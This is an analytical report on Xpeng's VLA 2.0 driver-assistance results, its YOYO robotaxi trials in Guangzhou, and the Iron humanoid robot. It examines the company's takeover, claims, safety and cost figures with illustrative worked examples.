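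Nearly every current model is now available with Xpeng's Turing chip. The company finished replacing Nvidia's chips across its main models in April 2026, when the middle and upper trims of its bestselling Mona M03 switched to the Turing, according to Caixin's *XPeng Completes Shift From Nvidia to In-House AI Chips Across Lineup* (2026). The full VLA 2.0, which needs at least two Turing chips, went to the P7, G7 and X9 from 19 March and to other models in April. The early results therefore come from buyers of expensive trims, who were probably keener than most to use the system.

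### The first months of VLA 2.0

Xpeng published its first results on 8 May. VLA 2.0 drove more than 50% of the distance in its first month, and takeovers per 100 km fell 25.87% from the month before, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG's Second-Gen VLA Smart Driving Mileage Share Exceeds 50% in First Month*. Trips with assisted driving from start to finish rose 27.84%. Over the May Day holiday, cars with the system covered 84.46 million km in assisted driving, and drivers used it in 93.21% of them on a typical day.

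The 93.21% figure probably counts any car that used the system at least once that day, so it is much easier to reach than a high share of distance. The 50% figure is more useful, but separate numbers for motorways and cities would be better still. A commuter who drives 30 km on a motorway and 10 km in town could reach 75% without using the system in town.

The share seems to have changed little after the first month. In mid-July, Xianming Liu of Xpeng put it at 50.44%, according to *小鹏加速高阶智驾出海，第二代VLA模型在德国通过本地化测试* (于, 2026). Either use levelled off quickly or Xpeng was repeating the spring figure.

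A 25.87% fall in takeovers means the car goes about 35% further between them. That is a large gain for one month, but small compared with Xpeng's goals for 2026. The company aimed to make that distance 25 times as long, according to *2026年主流车企城市NOA试驾报告* (黄, 2026), a report by an analyst at the Chinese broker Soochow Securities. It also aimed for a fiftyfold increase in the distance between takeovers made for safety. Those goals may use an earlier starting point, so the first month's gain isn't a direct measure of progress towards them.

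### How takeovers can fall without better driving

Takeovers per 100 km depend on the roads as well as the software. In the invented example below, the system needs one takeover per 100 km on main roads and five on narrow streets in both months, but drivers use it more on main roads in the second month.

| Invented example | Main roads | Narrow streets | Total | Takeovers per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
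| First month, distance | 500 km | 500 km | 1,000 km | |
| First month, takeovers | 5 | 25 | 30 | 3.0 |
| Second month, distance | 700 km | 300 km | 1,000 km | |
| Second month, takeovers | 7 | 15 | 22 | 2.2 |

The rate falls by 27%, slightly more than the fall Xpeng reported, though the software hasn't changed. A holiday could cause this because people drive further on motorways.

Drivers may also start to trust an improved system on difficult streets, which raises the takeover rate and hides some of the improvement. Xpeng's figures offer some evidence of this. Gasgoo reported that the total distance in assisted driving rose by 91.05% and the total time by 107.86%. If both figures cover the same period, the average speed fell by about 8%, so the system was probably doing more of its driving in slow traffic.

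Drivers can also change their habits. A driver who used to take over at a junction as a precaution may stop doing so after watching the car handle it 20 times. That makes the drive more pleasant, but it is dangerous if the driver has also stopped paying attention.

### VLA 2.0 Lite

The G9L Max was the first car to get VLA 2.0 Lite, in September 2026. At the AI Day in November, Xpeng reported three results for cars with one Turing chip, which TechWeb published without a sample size or the exact period of comparison:

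- The share of city distance driven with NGP rose by 30%.
- The average distance each car drove with NGP in cities rose by 25%.
- Takeovers per 100 km on small roads fell by 28%.

The 30% must be a relative increase, such as from 20% of city distance to 26%. An increase of 30 percentage points, such as from 20% to 50%, would have raised the distance by far more than 25% unless people had also driven much less in cities.

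The result for small roads is more convincing than an overall takeover rate, because a shift to motorways can't affect it. Small roads range from quiet lanes to alleys full of scooters, and drivers may have changed which ones they tried. But their city use was rising, so they probably hadn't limited themselves to the easiest streets. The Lite model most likely drives better than the software it replaced.

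It is harder to tell how Lite compares with the full VLA 2.0. Xpeng measures each version against what came before it, so improvements of 28% in Lite and 25.87% in the full version don't mean that the two are about equally good. The full version has also changed since May. Its September update predicts the next six seconds of traffic and keeps a memory of the previous 30, according to 孙 (2026) in *小鹏汽车第二代VLA大模型已实现L2至L4能力贯通*.

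### Insurance claims

TechWeb also carried Xpeng's statement that the claims rate of Xpeng-brand cars had fallen by 13.93% since VLA 2.0 came out. Claims are a more direct sign of harm than takeovers, since they usually follow real damage. But the figure appears to cover all Xpeng-brand cars, including those without VLA 2.0.

If so, assisted driving is unlikely to explain the whole fall. Suppose VLA 2.0 drives half the distance in the cars that have it and never causes a claim, and that accidents are otherwise spread evenly over distance. To cut the total by 13.93%, VLA 2.0 would have to be in at least 28% of Xpeng's cars, or about 390,000 of the 1.4 million delivered. The chips shipped by March could equip at most 100,000 cars with the full version, and Xpeng delivered only about 220,000 cars of all trims in the next six months.

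Other changes may have contributed. Newer cars may have better emergency braking, which also works when a person is driving. Claims can vary with the weather, and new models can attract more careful drivers. If the figure instead covers only cars with VLA 2.0, a safety benefit is more plausible. A fair test would still need to compare them with similar cars without the system over the same months.

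### Outside tests

In March 2026, Soochow Securities tested a pre-release version of VLA 2.0 in a new P7. Nearly 90 investors took part in 35 sessions in Shanghai, covering more than 260 km. Sessions averaged 1.66 takeovers, or about one every 4.5 km. The car did well at roundabouts and in negotiating with other traffic. U-turns caused most of its trouble, but it also chose the wrong lane or branch at forks and struggled when people stepped out from behind obstacles. The longer memory and traffic prediction in the September update could help with that last problem.

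The analyst is openly enthusiastic about Xpeng as an investment, so the test is not fully independent. But the analyst also lists the system's faults in some detail, including rushing through yellow lights and following too closely in Guangzhou.

The broker has also driven the same 20 km route in Shanghai since January 2025, so its results don't depend on a changing choice of roads. Takeovers fell from four in January 2025 to two in September and one in March 2026. That is encouraging, but with so few takeovers, the drop could be due to chance. If the system had not improved, the five takeovers in the first and last tests would be split at least as unevenly as four to one more than a third of the time.

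In the same month, the same software had one takeover per 20 km on the fixed route and one per 4.5 km in the investor sessions. The investors could adjust their routes to suit their tests and probably picked some hard places, so a takeover rate means little without a description of the route.

He Xiaopeng said in March that VLA 2.0 was nearly five times ahead of the industry's best systems in internal tests, according to ChinaEV Home's *Xpeng Unveils Second-Gen VLA, Claims Fivefold Edge in Race to L4 Autonomy* (2026). Soochow's comparison with an unnamed leading rival also favoured Xpeng, but by less. Neither car needed a takeover on an ordinary route. On a harder evening route, Xpeng's car needed two takeovers and the rival needed seven, mostly because the rival took wrong turnings. Wrong turnings waste time but are rarely dangerous, so this one drive doesn't show that Xpeng's system is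 safer.

A third comparison was with another company's robotaxi. Xpeng's car was smoother and faster, which passengers may well prefer, but it needed two takeovers, one because it stopped for a plastic curtain flapping on a parked tricycle. The robotaxi braked or jerked noticeably seven to ten times and took about five minutes longer over 3 km, but it completed the trip without a takeover.

### Recalls and the missing crash figures

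China's market regulator announced a recall of 33,473 Xpeng X9 cars in July 2026 because their front air springs could leak (Reuters, *Chinese EV maker Xpeng to recall 33473 X9 vehicles*). The fault is unrelated to the driving software. Xpeng registered another recall in August, of some G6, P7+ and X9 cars (东方财富网, *肇庆小鹏新能源投资有限公司召回部分小鹏G6、P7+、X9汽车*, 2026).

Chinese regulators do act on driver assistance. In September 2025, Xiaomi filed a recall of 116,887 SU7 cars over a risk in their motorway assistance, according to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi EV recalls over 116,000 SU7 vehicles in China* (2025). But a recall follows a known defect, so a system that has never been recalled can still crash more often than it should.

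To judge safety, an outsider would need the number of crashes during assisted driving and just after a driver takes over, along with the distance driven and the type of road. Xpeng's May figures included a distance but no crash count. The outsider would also need the crash rate for people driving the same cars on the same roads without assistance. If drivers use the system mainly on motorways, where there are usually fewer crashes per kilometre, it can look safer than a human driver even when it isn't.

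### Range in city traffic

Xpeng said the braking function due in December 2026 increased usable range by 12.4% in congested city traffic. TechWeb and Monika both reported that the baseline was driving with regenerative braking switched off. Most of the gain may therefore come from regenerative braking itself, which electric cars already have.

As an invented example, suppose a car can go 400 km in heavy traffic with regenerative braking off and 440 km with an ordinary fixed setting. A 12.4% gain over 400 km gives about 450 km, only 2.2% more than the ordinary setting. The new function might still be worth having because it slows the car more smoothly, but it would probably not add 12.4% to the range buyers get now.

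The 12.4% figure comes from Xpeng's tests, because customers did not yet have the function. The function is due to reach other cars with Turing chips, and some with Orin-X chips, after the first models.

### Tests in Europe

Xpeng began testing VLA 2.0 in Germany in July 2026, with He Xiaopeng riding along in Munich, and then tested it in the Netherlands and France. In November it opened test rides to the public at its Paris shop. Xpeng plans to start delivering NGP to European customers in the first half of 2027 if it gets permission by then, co-president Gu Hongdi said (孙, *小鹏集团三季度净亏8.7亿元，机器人明年将进门店试用*, 2026). The company is working with local regulators on this (TechNode, *XPENG targets 2027 European launch for advanced driver-assistance system*, 2026).

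Xpeng says it used the same model as in China and needed little extra training data. Europe would be a good test of whether the model has learned to drive in general or has mostly learned Chinese roads, because signs, priority rules and other drivers' habits all differ. But Xpeng's announcements give no distance or takeover rate for any of the three countries. Xpeng reports that the car coped with narrow streets, sharp bends and unfamiliar signs, which it could have done on a few well-chosen drives.

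Gu expects Europe to provide at least half of Xpeng's overseas sales, and exports earn more than twice the gross margin of sales in China.

### What the car results mean for Iron

The results from cars are most relevant to Iron's chip. Turing chips in customers' cars must withstand summer heat, winter cold and constant vibration, so if they rarely fail there, they probably won't fail often in an air-conditioned shop. Xpeng would make this case much stronger by publishing failure rates. The cars also show that Xpeng can send new AI models to large numbers of machines and keep improving them, as it will need to do with robots.

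Driving results don't show how well Iron can grip or balance. They also don't show whether sharing AI helps, since the cars could have improved just as much if Xpeng had never built a robot.

Iron will also lack a safeguard that the cars in all these figures had, a driver who could steer or brake. Shop staff can stop the robot if it goes to the wrong display, but they can't catch it if it falls. The most useful figures from its first months in Xpeng's shops would be how many tasks Iron finishes without help and how often it falls or accidentally touches someone.

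## Robotaxi road trials

Xpeng's robotaxi went from regular road tests in January 2026 to carrying passengers with no one in the driver's seat in November. That is fast, but the company has announced only a little over 2,000 test rides, all in Guangzhou. A year earlier, Baidu's robotaxis were already giving more rides than that every two hours. Xpeng's main advantage is that it builds the robotaxi from a car it already sells in large numbers.

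### The car and its backups

The robotaxi is a GX, Xpeng's flagship model, with four Turing chips and VLA 2.0. It uses neither lidar nor detailed maps. Reports differ on whether it has radar. Inside China Auto's *XPeng Announces Robotaxis, Updated ADAS, New Robot, and New Flying Car* described a design with cameras and radar, while *小鹏获批广州全域L4级Robotaxi示范运营资质* (郑, 2026) called the finished car vision-only. Radar would give the car a useful check on its cameras because it measures distance directly and works in fog.

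In a supervised car, the driver is the backup. If the power steering fails, the driver can still turn the wheel with more effort, and if the computer freezes, the driver can brake. With nobody in the driver's seat, the car needs backup hardware that can steer and brake, at least until it has stopped somewhere safe.

Xpeng says the robotaxi has "sixfold" redundancy covering steering, braking, power supply and other systems, according to 快科技's *没有司机的出租车登场！小鹏Robotaxi定名“悠游”打车小程序已上线* (2026). This probably means six systems have backups, not that the car has six copies of each. A backup takes over within 100 milliseconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 1.7 metres.

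Two systems are much safer than one if their failures are unrelated. If each of two braking systems fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. But water in a shared connector or a bug in shared software could disable both at once, so engineers also have to keep the two systems separate.

Backup hardware also can't correct a mistake by the driving model. If two computers run the same model on the same images, both will miss the same pedestrian. Lidar could catch some of these mistakes because it measures distance differently. Xpeng saves money by leaving lidar out, but its cameras and driving model then have to be more reliable.

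### From test drivers to an empty driver's seat

Guangzhou gave Xpeng permission to test Level 4 driving on public roads in January 2026, at first with an employee in the driver's seat. Xpeng set up a robotaxi unit in March and built the first production car in May. On 9 July, He Xiaopeng took the first employee ride from outside the company's offices, according to 实时速报's *小鹏汽车Robotaxi内测第一单完成，CEO何小鹏“首吃螃蟹* (2026). This was the first time the whole process worked, from booking online to riding in the car. 黄 (2026), in *小鹏Robotaxi开启无人测试*, dated the start of employee rides to June, so some may have taken place before online booking was ready.

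In August, Xpeng got permission to test with nobody in the driver's seat on certain public roads in Guangzhou. Staff monitored the car through a cloud platform and could take control remotely, according to 实时速报's *已实现L2至L4能力贯通！小鹏官宣进入主驾无人关键道路验证* (2026).

Xpeng named the service XPENG YOYO (小鹏悠游) on 8 October. It also opened a booking app to people outside the company who had an invitation code. TechNode's *XPENG names robotaxi service YOYO and opens invitation-based registration in China* (2026) reported that employees had paid 1 yuan a ride in earlier tests. That was enough to test the payment system, but it doesn't show what passengers would pay for a normal ride.

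On 26 October, Xpeng announced a permit for demonstration services throughout Guangzhou. Most companies have permission only for parts of a city, according to 郑. The service may cover less of the city than the permit allows. Earlier that month, passengers could travel only within a designated area, which Xpeng planned to expand gradually.

Passenger rides with an empty driver's seat began in November. IT之家's *小鹏Robotaxi开启主驾无人载客体验，已获批L4级示范运营资质* (2026) reported the announcement on the morning of the AI Day. Xpeng plans to extend these rides to its demonstration service in some areas by the end of the year. Car blogger 车评人小杜's post *何小鹏宣布小鹏Robotaxi命名悠游本月向公众开放* (2026) reported that He Xiaopeng told a company anniversary event on 5 December that YOYO would open to the public that month. It is unclear whether passengers will still need an invitation.

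### What "driverless" means in these trials

An employee may still be in the car when the driver's seat is empty. Chinese cities often approve driverless services in stages, and a safety operator may move to the passenger seat before leaving the car altogether. Xpeng's November announcement refers only to the driver's seat.

This may explain an apparent change in the schedule. According to Gasgoo's *XPENG YOYO Secures L4 Autonomous Driving Demo Permit* (2026), Xpeng planned in late October to start carrying passengers without safety drivers in 2027. A month later it was already carrying passengers with the driver's seat empty. Xpeng may be ahead of schedule, or the 2027 target may be for cars with no staff on board.

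Remote staff can help when a car is stuck behind roadworks or can't find its passenger, but they are too slow to prevent most crashes. If the video takes 0.2 seconds to arrive and the operator needs one second to react, a car at 60 km/h travels 20 metres before the operator responds. The car must therefore handle emergencies itself and stop safely if it loses its connection.

Xpeng has not announced how many cars each remote operator supervises. That number will greatly affect costs, because a service with one operator per car needs as many operators as a regular taxi service needs drivers.

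### How small the trial is

Xpeng has not announced the size of its fleet either, but the number of rides suggests it is small. The company completed more than 2,000 rides in about two months of employee testing, or roughly 33 a day, which three or four cars could handle if each gave ten rides a day.

The count also hardly rose afterwards. Gasgoo's *XPENG Robotaxi completes over 2,000 internal tests in Guangzhou* (2026) put it at over 2,000 as of 24 August, and 快科技 gave over 2,200 on 8 October. 黄 reported that Xpeng was still using "over 2,000" in mid-November. Either the company gave few employee rides in the autumn or it stopped updating the figure. These totals don't show how many outside passengers have used YOYO.

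Xpeng's announcements also omit the distance driven, the number of remote interventions and the number of crashes. There appear to be no public reports of a serious crash, but that is weak evidence of safety with so few rides.

The problem is that serious crashes are rare. If a car has on average *r* serious crashes per kilometre, its chance of driving *n* kilometres without one is about

*e*^(−*rn*).

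If human taxi drivers have one serious crash per million kilometres and Xpeng's 2,200 rides averaged 10 km each, a robotaxi as safe as those drivers would have a 98% chance of covering the total 22,000 km without a serious crash. A robotaxi ten times as dangerous would still have an 80% chance, so a clean record over that distance would not be enough to distinguish between them.

*rn* has to reach about 3 to show with 95% confidence that the robotaxi is no more dangerous than those human drivers, which means 3 million km without a serious crash. A hundred cars each driving 200 km a day would need 150 days, and a single crash would make the test longer. The cars would also have to drive without a safety driver, because an employee at the wheel can prevent the crashes the test is meant to count. For that reason, Xpeng's early employee rides probably don't qualify.

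A small trial measures common problems much better than rare ones. If remote staff had to help in 5% of rides, 2,200 rides would include about 110 such cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about one percentage point. Xpeng could also learn how often the car brakes hard for no reason or stops in the wrong place.

Xpeng plans to use the demonstration service mainly to study how to run a fleet. It will collect data on how much of the time the cars are in use, how well it matches them to passengers, and what the service costs, according to Monika's *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *小鹏Robotaxi获批L4级示范运营资质，初期凭邀请码体验* (2026) added that Xpeng will work on how it handles abnormal events.

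### The 2025 promises

Inside China Auto reported that the three robotaxi models Xpeng promised for 2026 would have five, six and seven seats, and that Xpeng had designed them from the start to drive themselves. The table compares Xpeng's November 2025 plan, as reported by Inside China Auto and TechNode, with the situation in early December 2026.

| Plan in November 2025 | Position in December 2026 | Result |
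|---|---|---|
| Three models in 2026 | One model, based on the GX | Partly met |
| Mass production in 2026 | First production car in May, total number not announced | Started |
| Trial services in Guangzhou and other cities in 2026 | Invitation-only service in Guangzhou | Partly met |
| Bookings through the map app Amap | Bookings through Xpeng's own app, with Amap still named as a partner | Changed for now |
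| Small businesses can buy fleets of at least 30 cars | Individuals and small businesses may take part once the law allows | No date |
| A "Robo" version of existing models for private buyers | Level 4 in private cars is the final goal for NGP | No date |

The biggest shortfall is in the number of models. Xpeng kept to its schedule for one robotaxi by adapting an existing car, the GX, and the purpose-built YOYO-01 is due in 2027. This was probably a sensible choice, because the GX can test the driving system and the booking service as well as a new vehicle could. If the trial goes badly, Xpeng can also change the YOYO-01's design before building many.

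Xpeng describes YOYO-01 as a vehicle for the "end market". At the AI Day, He Xiaopeng showed a plan in which individuals and very small businesses could earn money from robotaxis where regulations permit, according to 快科技's *小鹏Robotaxi再放大招！终端市场定制车型YOYO01官宣* (2026). The plan would let Xpeng sell cars to many small owners as well as a few large operators. But an owner with one robotaxi would still need it cleaned, charged and collected when it breaks down, and would probably have to buy those services from a larger company.

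### Who runs the fleets and who gets paid

Partners would run the fleets, and Xpeng would earn money from hardware sales, technical services and a share of fares. The company describes its vehicle and driving software as a package that a partner can deploy almost as soon as it arrives. Xpeng plans to refine the service in Guangzhou first and offer the package to partners worldwide in 2027. It expects large-scale growth to start overseas in 2028, 黄 reported.

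Under this arrangement, Xpeng doesn't have to buy thousands of cars for its own fleet, which is useful because it still loses money. It also receives income when it sells each car, even if the partner's service later does badly. However, partners will want evidence that the service can make a profit, and Xpeng has to run at least a small fleet itself to provide it.

He Xiaopeng expects robotaxis in Guangzhou to break even per vehicle in the second half of 2027 at the earliest, according to 快科技. Breaking even per vehicle is easier than making the whole business profitable, because the per-vehicle calculation normally leaves out most research and development costs.

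An invented example shows how much remote supervision could affect profit. Suppose a car gives 20 rides a day at 20 yuan each, earning 400 yuan. The vehicle, electricity, cleaning and insurance cost 250 yuan a day, and staffing a remote operator's desk costs 600 yuan a day.

| Cars per remote operator | Remote staff cost per car | Daily profit per car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 yuan | −450 yuan |
| 4 | 150 yuan | 0 yuan |
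| 10 | 60 yuan | 90 yuan |

The same car can make or lose money depending on how often it needs help, so better driving software raises a partner's profits even if fares and vehicle prices stay the same.

Foreign partners will need more than results from Guangzhou, because each country has its own approval process and the cars will have to cope with different roads and driving habits. Xpeng's tests of VLA 2.0 in Europe had a driver in the car, so they are only a first step towards a robotaxi service there. Monika reported that Xpeng was in talks with several European ride companies as of October.

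### Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide

Xpeng's main Chinese rivals were already far ahead a year before it got its Guangzhou permit. Baidu reported that its Apollo Go service gave 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, or about 34,000 a day. In their results for the same quarter, Pony.ai reported a fleet of 961 robotaxis and WeRide reported about 750. Pony.ai planned to have more than 3,000 by the end of 2026, so the gap is probably wider now.

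Pony.ai and WeRide also operate in Guangzhou. Pony.ai said in November 2025 that its newest robotaxis had reached break-even per vehicle there. He Xiaopeng hopes Xpeng will do the same about two years later. Xpeng's citywide permit is valuable, but its two rivals already have experience running hundreds of cars, including cleaning them, charging them and dealing with problems such as passengers leaving doors open.

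The three rivals' robotaxis use lidar as well as cameras, so their records show that driverless taxis can work in Chinese cities, but not that cars without lidar can be as safe. Xpeng would need a much larger trial to show that its system is safe enough. If it is, the company could have cheaper hardware and may be able to expand to new cities faster because it doesn't need detailed maps.

Xpeng can also build cars itself, while Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide rely on carmakers. This could help if demand grows quickly, but it matters less while software safety or the number of permits limits the size of a fleet.

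### What sharing with the GX saves

Xpeng delivered more than 20,000 GX cars in the third quarter of 2026, 黄 reported. A robotaxi that uses the same body, battery and motors can therefore share design and factory tooling costs with many other cars. If these costs came to 1 billion yuan, they would add 1 million yuan to the cost of each car when spread over 1,000 robotaxis alone, but only about 12,300 yuan when spread over those robotaxis and 80,000 ordinary GX cars.

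Xpeng can also use the same repair parts and methods for the robotaxi and the ordinary GX, and faults in a motor or door lock are likely to appear in customers' cars before they appear in a small robotaxi fleet. But sharing saves little on the backup systems, the cloud platform or the safety tests, which ordinary GX cars don't need. It also means the robotaxi has features of an expensive private car, such as reclining "zero-gravity" seats, that a cheap taxi could do without.

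YOYO-01 could be cheaper to run if Xpeng designs it for constant use by passengers. But the more its body differs from those of Xpeng's other cars, the more of the design and tooling cost its own sales will have to cover. Xpeng could keep much of the saving from shared parts by using the same batteries, motors and chips as its other cars under a new body.

The shared software probably saves even more, because Xpeng doesn't have to develop a separate driving model for each product. Customers' cars can also benefit from work on the robotaxi. 快科技 reported that the robotaxi will be the first vehicle to use Xpeng's VLT (vision-language-thinking) model, which interprets complicated scenes and plans several steps ahead. Xpeng then plans to bring the model to customers' cars.

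Shared software can also spread faults. A change that makes VLA 2.0 smoother on a motorway might make it slower to stop for someone stepping out from behind a van. An attentive driver could make up for that in a customer's car, but not in a driverless robotaxi, so Xpeng has to test each update separately for the robotaxi, even when the model is the same.

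## Iron's demonstrations, production and first jobs

Iron can walk, talk with visitors and show them around, but Xpeng hasn't published evidence that it does any job as well as a person at a similar cost. In its one long work trial, the robot tightened screws in Xpeng's factory for a year, and the company concluded that employees did it better and more cheaply. Xpeng's production line could now build far more robots than its shops need, so its plans for 2027 depend on finding useful work for them elsewhere.

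### The robot shown in November 2026

Iron is 170 cm tall and weighs 62 kg, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026). Of its 76 degrees of freedom, 42 are in the hands, nine in the hips and waist and three in the neck, which leaves 22 for the arms and everything else. The version Xpeng announced in 2025 had 82, with 22 in each hand instead of 21, according to Monika's *XPENG unveils next-generation humanoid robot IRON*. Every joint adds weight, cost and another part that can break, so having fewer may well be an improvement.

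Xpeng also says Iron can perform 33 types of flexible operation. Hand researchers often use a list of 33 human grasps, so Xpeng may mean that Iron's hand can form each of them. That would be useful, but it wouldn't mean Iron can do 33 jobs.

Iron has more than 1,500 touch points, which matter in a shop because a child may tug at the robot from behind or a customer may brush past it.

IRON VLM, one of the AI models on Iron's three Turing chips, handles conversation in more than a dozen languages, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Plans Global Launch in Second Half of Next Year* (2026). Iron can map a building after walking through it once and find its way without an internet connection. Staff can give it a list of tasks by voice or app. It can also charge itself, return to its post and report its faults, TechWeb reported. These functions could matter as much as conversation, because a robot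 that needs daily help from an engineer saves little labour.

Iron can work for an hour and a half after charging for twenty minutes, so over a long day it would be available about 82% of the time. To keep its door staffed at all times, a shop would need a second robot or a person to cover the charging breaks, even though Xpeng advertises round-the-clock availability.

He Xiaopeng said Iron can survive a splash but can't work in the rain, and that its hands are still at an early stage. He said the robot "certainly won't be a perfect employee" and is best suited to stable, repetitive tasks for now.

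### Safety measures

A 62 kg robot that falls over releases roughly 500 joules, about as much as a 5 kg weight dropped from 10 metres. Iron's soft covering would spread the impact, but the fall could still injure a small child, so preventing falls is a large part of making the robot safe around people.

Iron tries to recover its balance when it starts to tip, and checks itself for damage if it falls. It can keep hold of an object when someone bumps into the robot. A separate motion monitor works alongside the programs that plan and control its movements. Such monitors usually check speeds, forces and joint positions against fixed limits, so they can catch a dangerous command even if the AI model that issued it has interpreted the scene incorrectly.

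Iron has two communication routes, so a single loose cable shouldn't cut off its controls. A bad command would arrive by both routes, so the motion monitor has to catch it.

People can stop Iron through an app, with buttons on its body or with a remote control that has an emergency stop. A robot that freezes mid-stride can fall, so a good emergency stop would first bring the feet into a stable position, which takes time. Xpeng's announcements list these controls but don't include how long a stop takes, how hard the robot can hit someone or how many hours it walks between falls.

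### What people have seen Iron do

The table compares Iron's main public appearances and one company video.

| Occasion | What Iron did | How much was autonomous | Who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showroom tour, November 2025 (older version) | Guided visitors at Xpeng's headquarters | Navigation, according to Xpeng, with prepared product speeches | Visiting journalists |
| AI Day, November 2025 | Walked across a stage | Unclear | Audience and online viewers |
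| Shenzhen shopping centre, 31 January 2026 | Walked, turned, raised an arm and fell | Followed a choreographed routine | Shoppers, some of whom filmed it |
| Production line, 8 September 2026 | Walked off the line | All of it, according to Xpeng | Guests at a company event |
| Video of a mock home, 24 November 2026 | Picked up a book, poured wine and plugged itself in | All of it, according to Xpeng | Xpeng staff |
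| AI Day, 25 November 2026 | Gave a speech and answered questions | Answers reportedly unscripted, speech probably prepared | More than 2,000 people |
| Guangzhou Auto Show, 27 November 2026 | Eight robots received and guided visitors | Unclear | Visitors to the show |

"Autonomous" can mean several things for a walking robot. Iron may keep its own balance while a person steers it with a joystick, or it may follow a planned route without noticing anyone in the way. A smooth walk across an empty stage is good evidence of balance and joint control, but only weak evidence that the robot can decide what to do.

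In 2025, Xpeng's team cut open the covering on Iron's leg while the robot was switched on, 徐 reported. This ruled out a human performer inside, but not an operator controlling the robot from elsewhere in the building.

The showroom tour that month is better evidence of autonomy, although it involved an older robot. Electrek's reporter watched the tour and relayed Xpeng's assurance that nobody was controlling the robot remotely. Electrek also reported that Iron navigated using the neural networks from Xpeng's cars. If so, navigation is among the abilities that have benefited most directly from Xpeng's car business, which makes sense because cars and robots both have to find a clear path.

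At the Shenzhen shopping centre, Iron turned to face the crowd and lost its balance as it lifted an arm. Staff ran forward but couldn't catch it before it landed face first (Ngo, *China’s Xpeng humanoid robot faceplants during public debut*, 2026). It couldn't get up, so they carried it away (The Standard, *Xpengs first humanoid robot falls and fails to get up*). He Xiaopeng compared the fall to a child learning to walk. An Xpeng vice president argued that it had at least eased suspicions that Iron was a human performer (TechNode, *Xpeng's humanoid robot IRON falls at debut*, 2026).

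When a robot raises an arm, its weight shifts forward, and its legs and hips have to compensate. A shop guide does this all day as it points at cars. One fall isn't enough to establish how often Iron falls, and Xpeng has had most of a year since then to improve its balance. But staff were standing close by, ready to help, and couldn't prevent the fall.

The 2026 speech tested different abilities. 新京报's *小鹏机器人IRON可对话，能中英文演讲* (2026) reported that Iron spoke in Chinese and English, opening with a joke about being nervous but unable to blush, then talked with He Xiaopeng and took questions. The questions were unscripted and nobody controlled the robot remotely, according to Faisal's *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor* (2026). Answering live is harder than giving a prepared speech, but an AI model on a phone could do it too. Iron also stood, turned and gestured steadily while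 it talked, which a phone could not do.

The home video shows the most difficult handwork but provides the weakest evidence. According to 王, Xpeng said that a large AI model drove every action, with no preset program and no human help. Even if that is accurate, a company can film a task 50 times and publish the best attempt. A robot that pours wine successfully nine times in ten could look perfect in a video, but if it poured wine every day, it would probably spill some within two weeks.

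The auto show came closest to real work, since the robots had to deal with the public in a busy hall. The published accounts list the robots' duties but don't give useful figures, such as how many visitors each robot helped or how often staff stepped in.

### A year of tightening screws

In spring 2025, Xpeng said that Iron had started training in a factory, *XPeng's AI humanoid robot aiming for mass production in 2026* reported. The company gave it what seemed to be the easiest human task to replace, tightening screws on the assembly line with a power tool. That November, He Xiaopeng said that after a year Iron still wasn't as good as the employees, and that the cost of repairs and replacements made it uneconomic to use on a large scale, Electrek reported.

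This account comes from Xpeng and gives no figures for speed, errors or cost. It is still fairly convincing, because Xpeng is about to sell robots and has little reason to invent a failure.

An invented example shows why repairs matter so much. The cost of getting one worker's output from a robot is

(price ÷ years of service + yearly repairs) ÷ output compared with a worker.

Suppose a robot costs 300,000 yuan, lasts four years, needs 60,000 yuan of repairs a year and works at 60% of a person's speed. Using robots to match one worker's output would then cost 225,000 yuan a year, while an employee might cost 100,000. Even if the robots were free, repairs alone would cost as much as the employee, because 60,000 divided by 0.6 is 100,000.

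Robot makers often point out that a robot can work more than one shift. The longer hours lower costs only if the robot is durable. With two shifts, this robot would produce 1.2 times a single worker's output, but its repair bill would double, so one worker's output would still cost 162,500 yuan. If the extra use also halved the robot's life to two years, that cost would return to 225,000 yuan.

Screw-tightening also makes poor use of a humanoid's body. The screws are always in the same places, so a fixed arm can do the job without legs, a battery or 42 joints in its hands. A humanoid makes more sense where the work changes often or the building is designed for people. The trial tested a task that suits a fixed arm and used an older version of Iron, so it doesn't show that humanoids can never be worth using in factories. He Xiaopeng said in 2025 that industrial use would probably take three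 to five years.

### Why reception and sales come first

He Xiaopeng now believes that guiding customers in shops and visitors in museums already makes more economic sense than factory work, according to 孙 (2026) in *何小鹏：人形机器人定价将超30万元*. CGTN (2025) and Electrek both reported from the 2025 AI Day that Iron would begin with service work, so Xpeng had probably given up on factory work as the first job by then.

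A guide mostly needs to talk, walk slowly and point, so the job draws on Iron's strengths and makes little use of its hands. A customer may not mind if Iron takes three seconds longer to reach a car, but a three-second delay at every screw could hold up an assembly line. A humanoid also attracts attention, which is useful in a showroom but not on a production line.

凤凰网's *小鹏人形机器人定价将超30万元* (2026) explained the order differently, arguing that service tasks are more structured than industrial ones. That seems doubtful, because customers walk in front of the robot, change the subject and bring children, whereas a factory can put every part in the same position. Service work is easier for Iron mainly because small mistakes do less harm. A wrong answer about a car's boot space is easy to correct, but a loose screw may go unnoticed until the car is on the road.

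The value of a guide is also harder to measure. A factory can count screws, but a shop can't easily tell whether a customer bought a car because of Iron. A tablet could also answer many of the same questions for much less money. Xpeng could measure Iron's effect by putting robots in randomly chosen shops and comparing sales and staff hours with the other shops. The comparison would have to run for months, because the first customers may come just to see the robot.

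### The production line and the schedule

Xpeng started its robot production line on 8 September 2026, after eight years of research and eight generations of prototypes. The company says machines carry out more than 80% of the core manufacturing processes. The line has more than 600 AI-assisted quality checks, and the robot goes through more than 1,000 tests to automotive standards. Production is one of the clearer ways Xpeng benefits from being a carmaker, since most robotics laboratories lack the skill to assemble thousands of identical machines with few faults.

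Xpeng's target date for mass-producing Iron stayed the same for most of 2026. In April, co-president Gu Hongdi expected mass production in the fourth quarter, Malay Mail (2026) reported. On 13 October, the target was still the end of the year, according to TechNode's *XPENG plans humanoid robot deliveries in 2027 and European rollout* (2026). At its AI Day six weeks later, Xpeng moved the date to January 2027.

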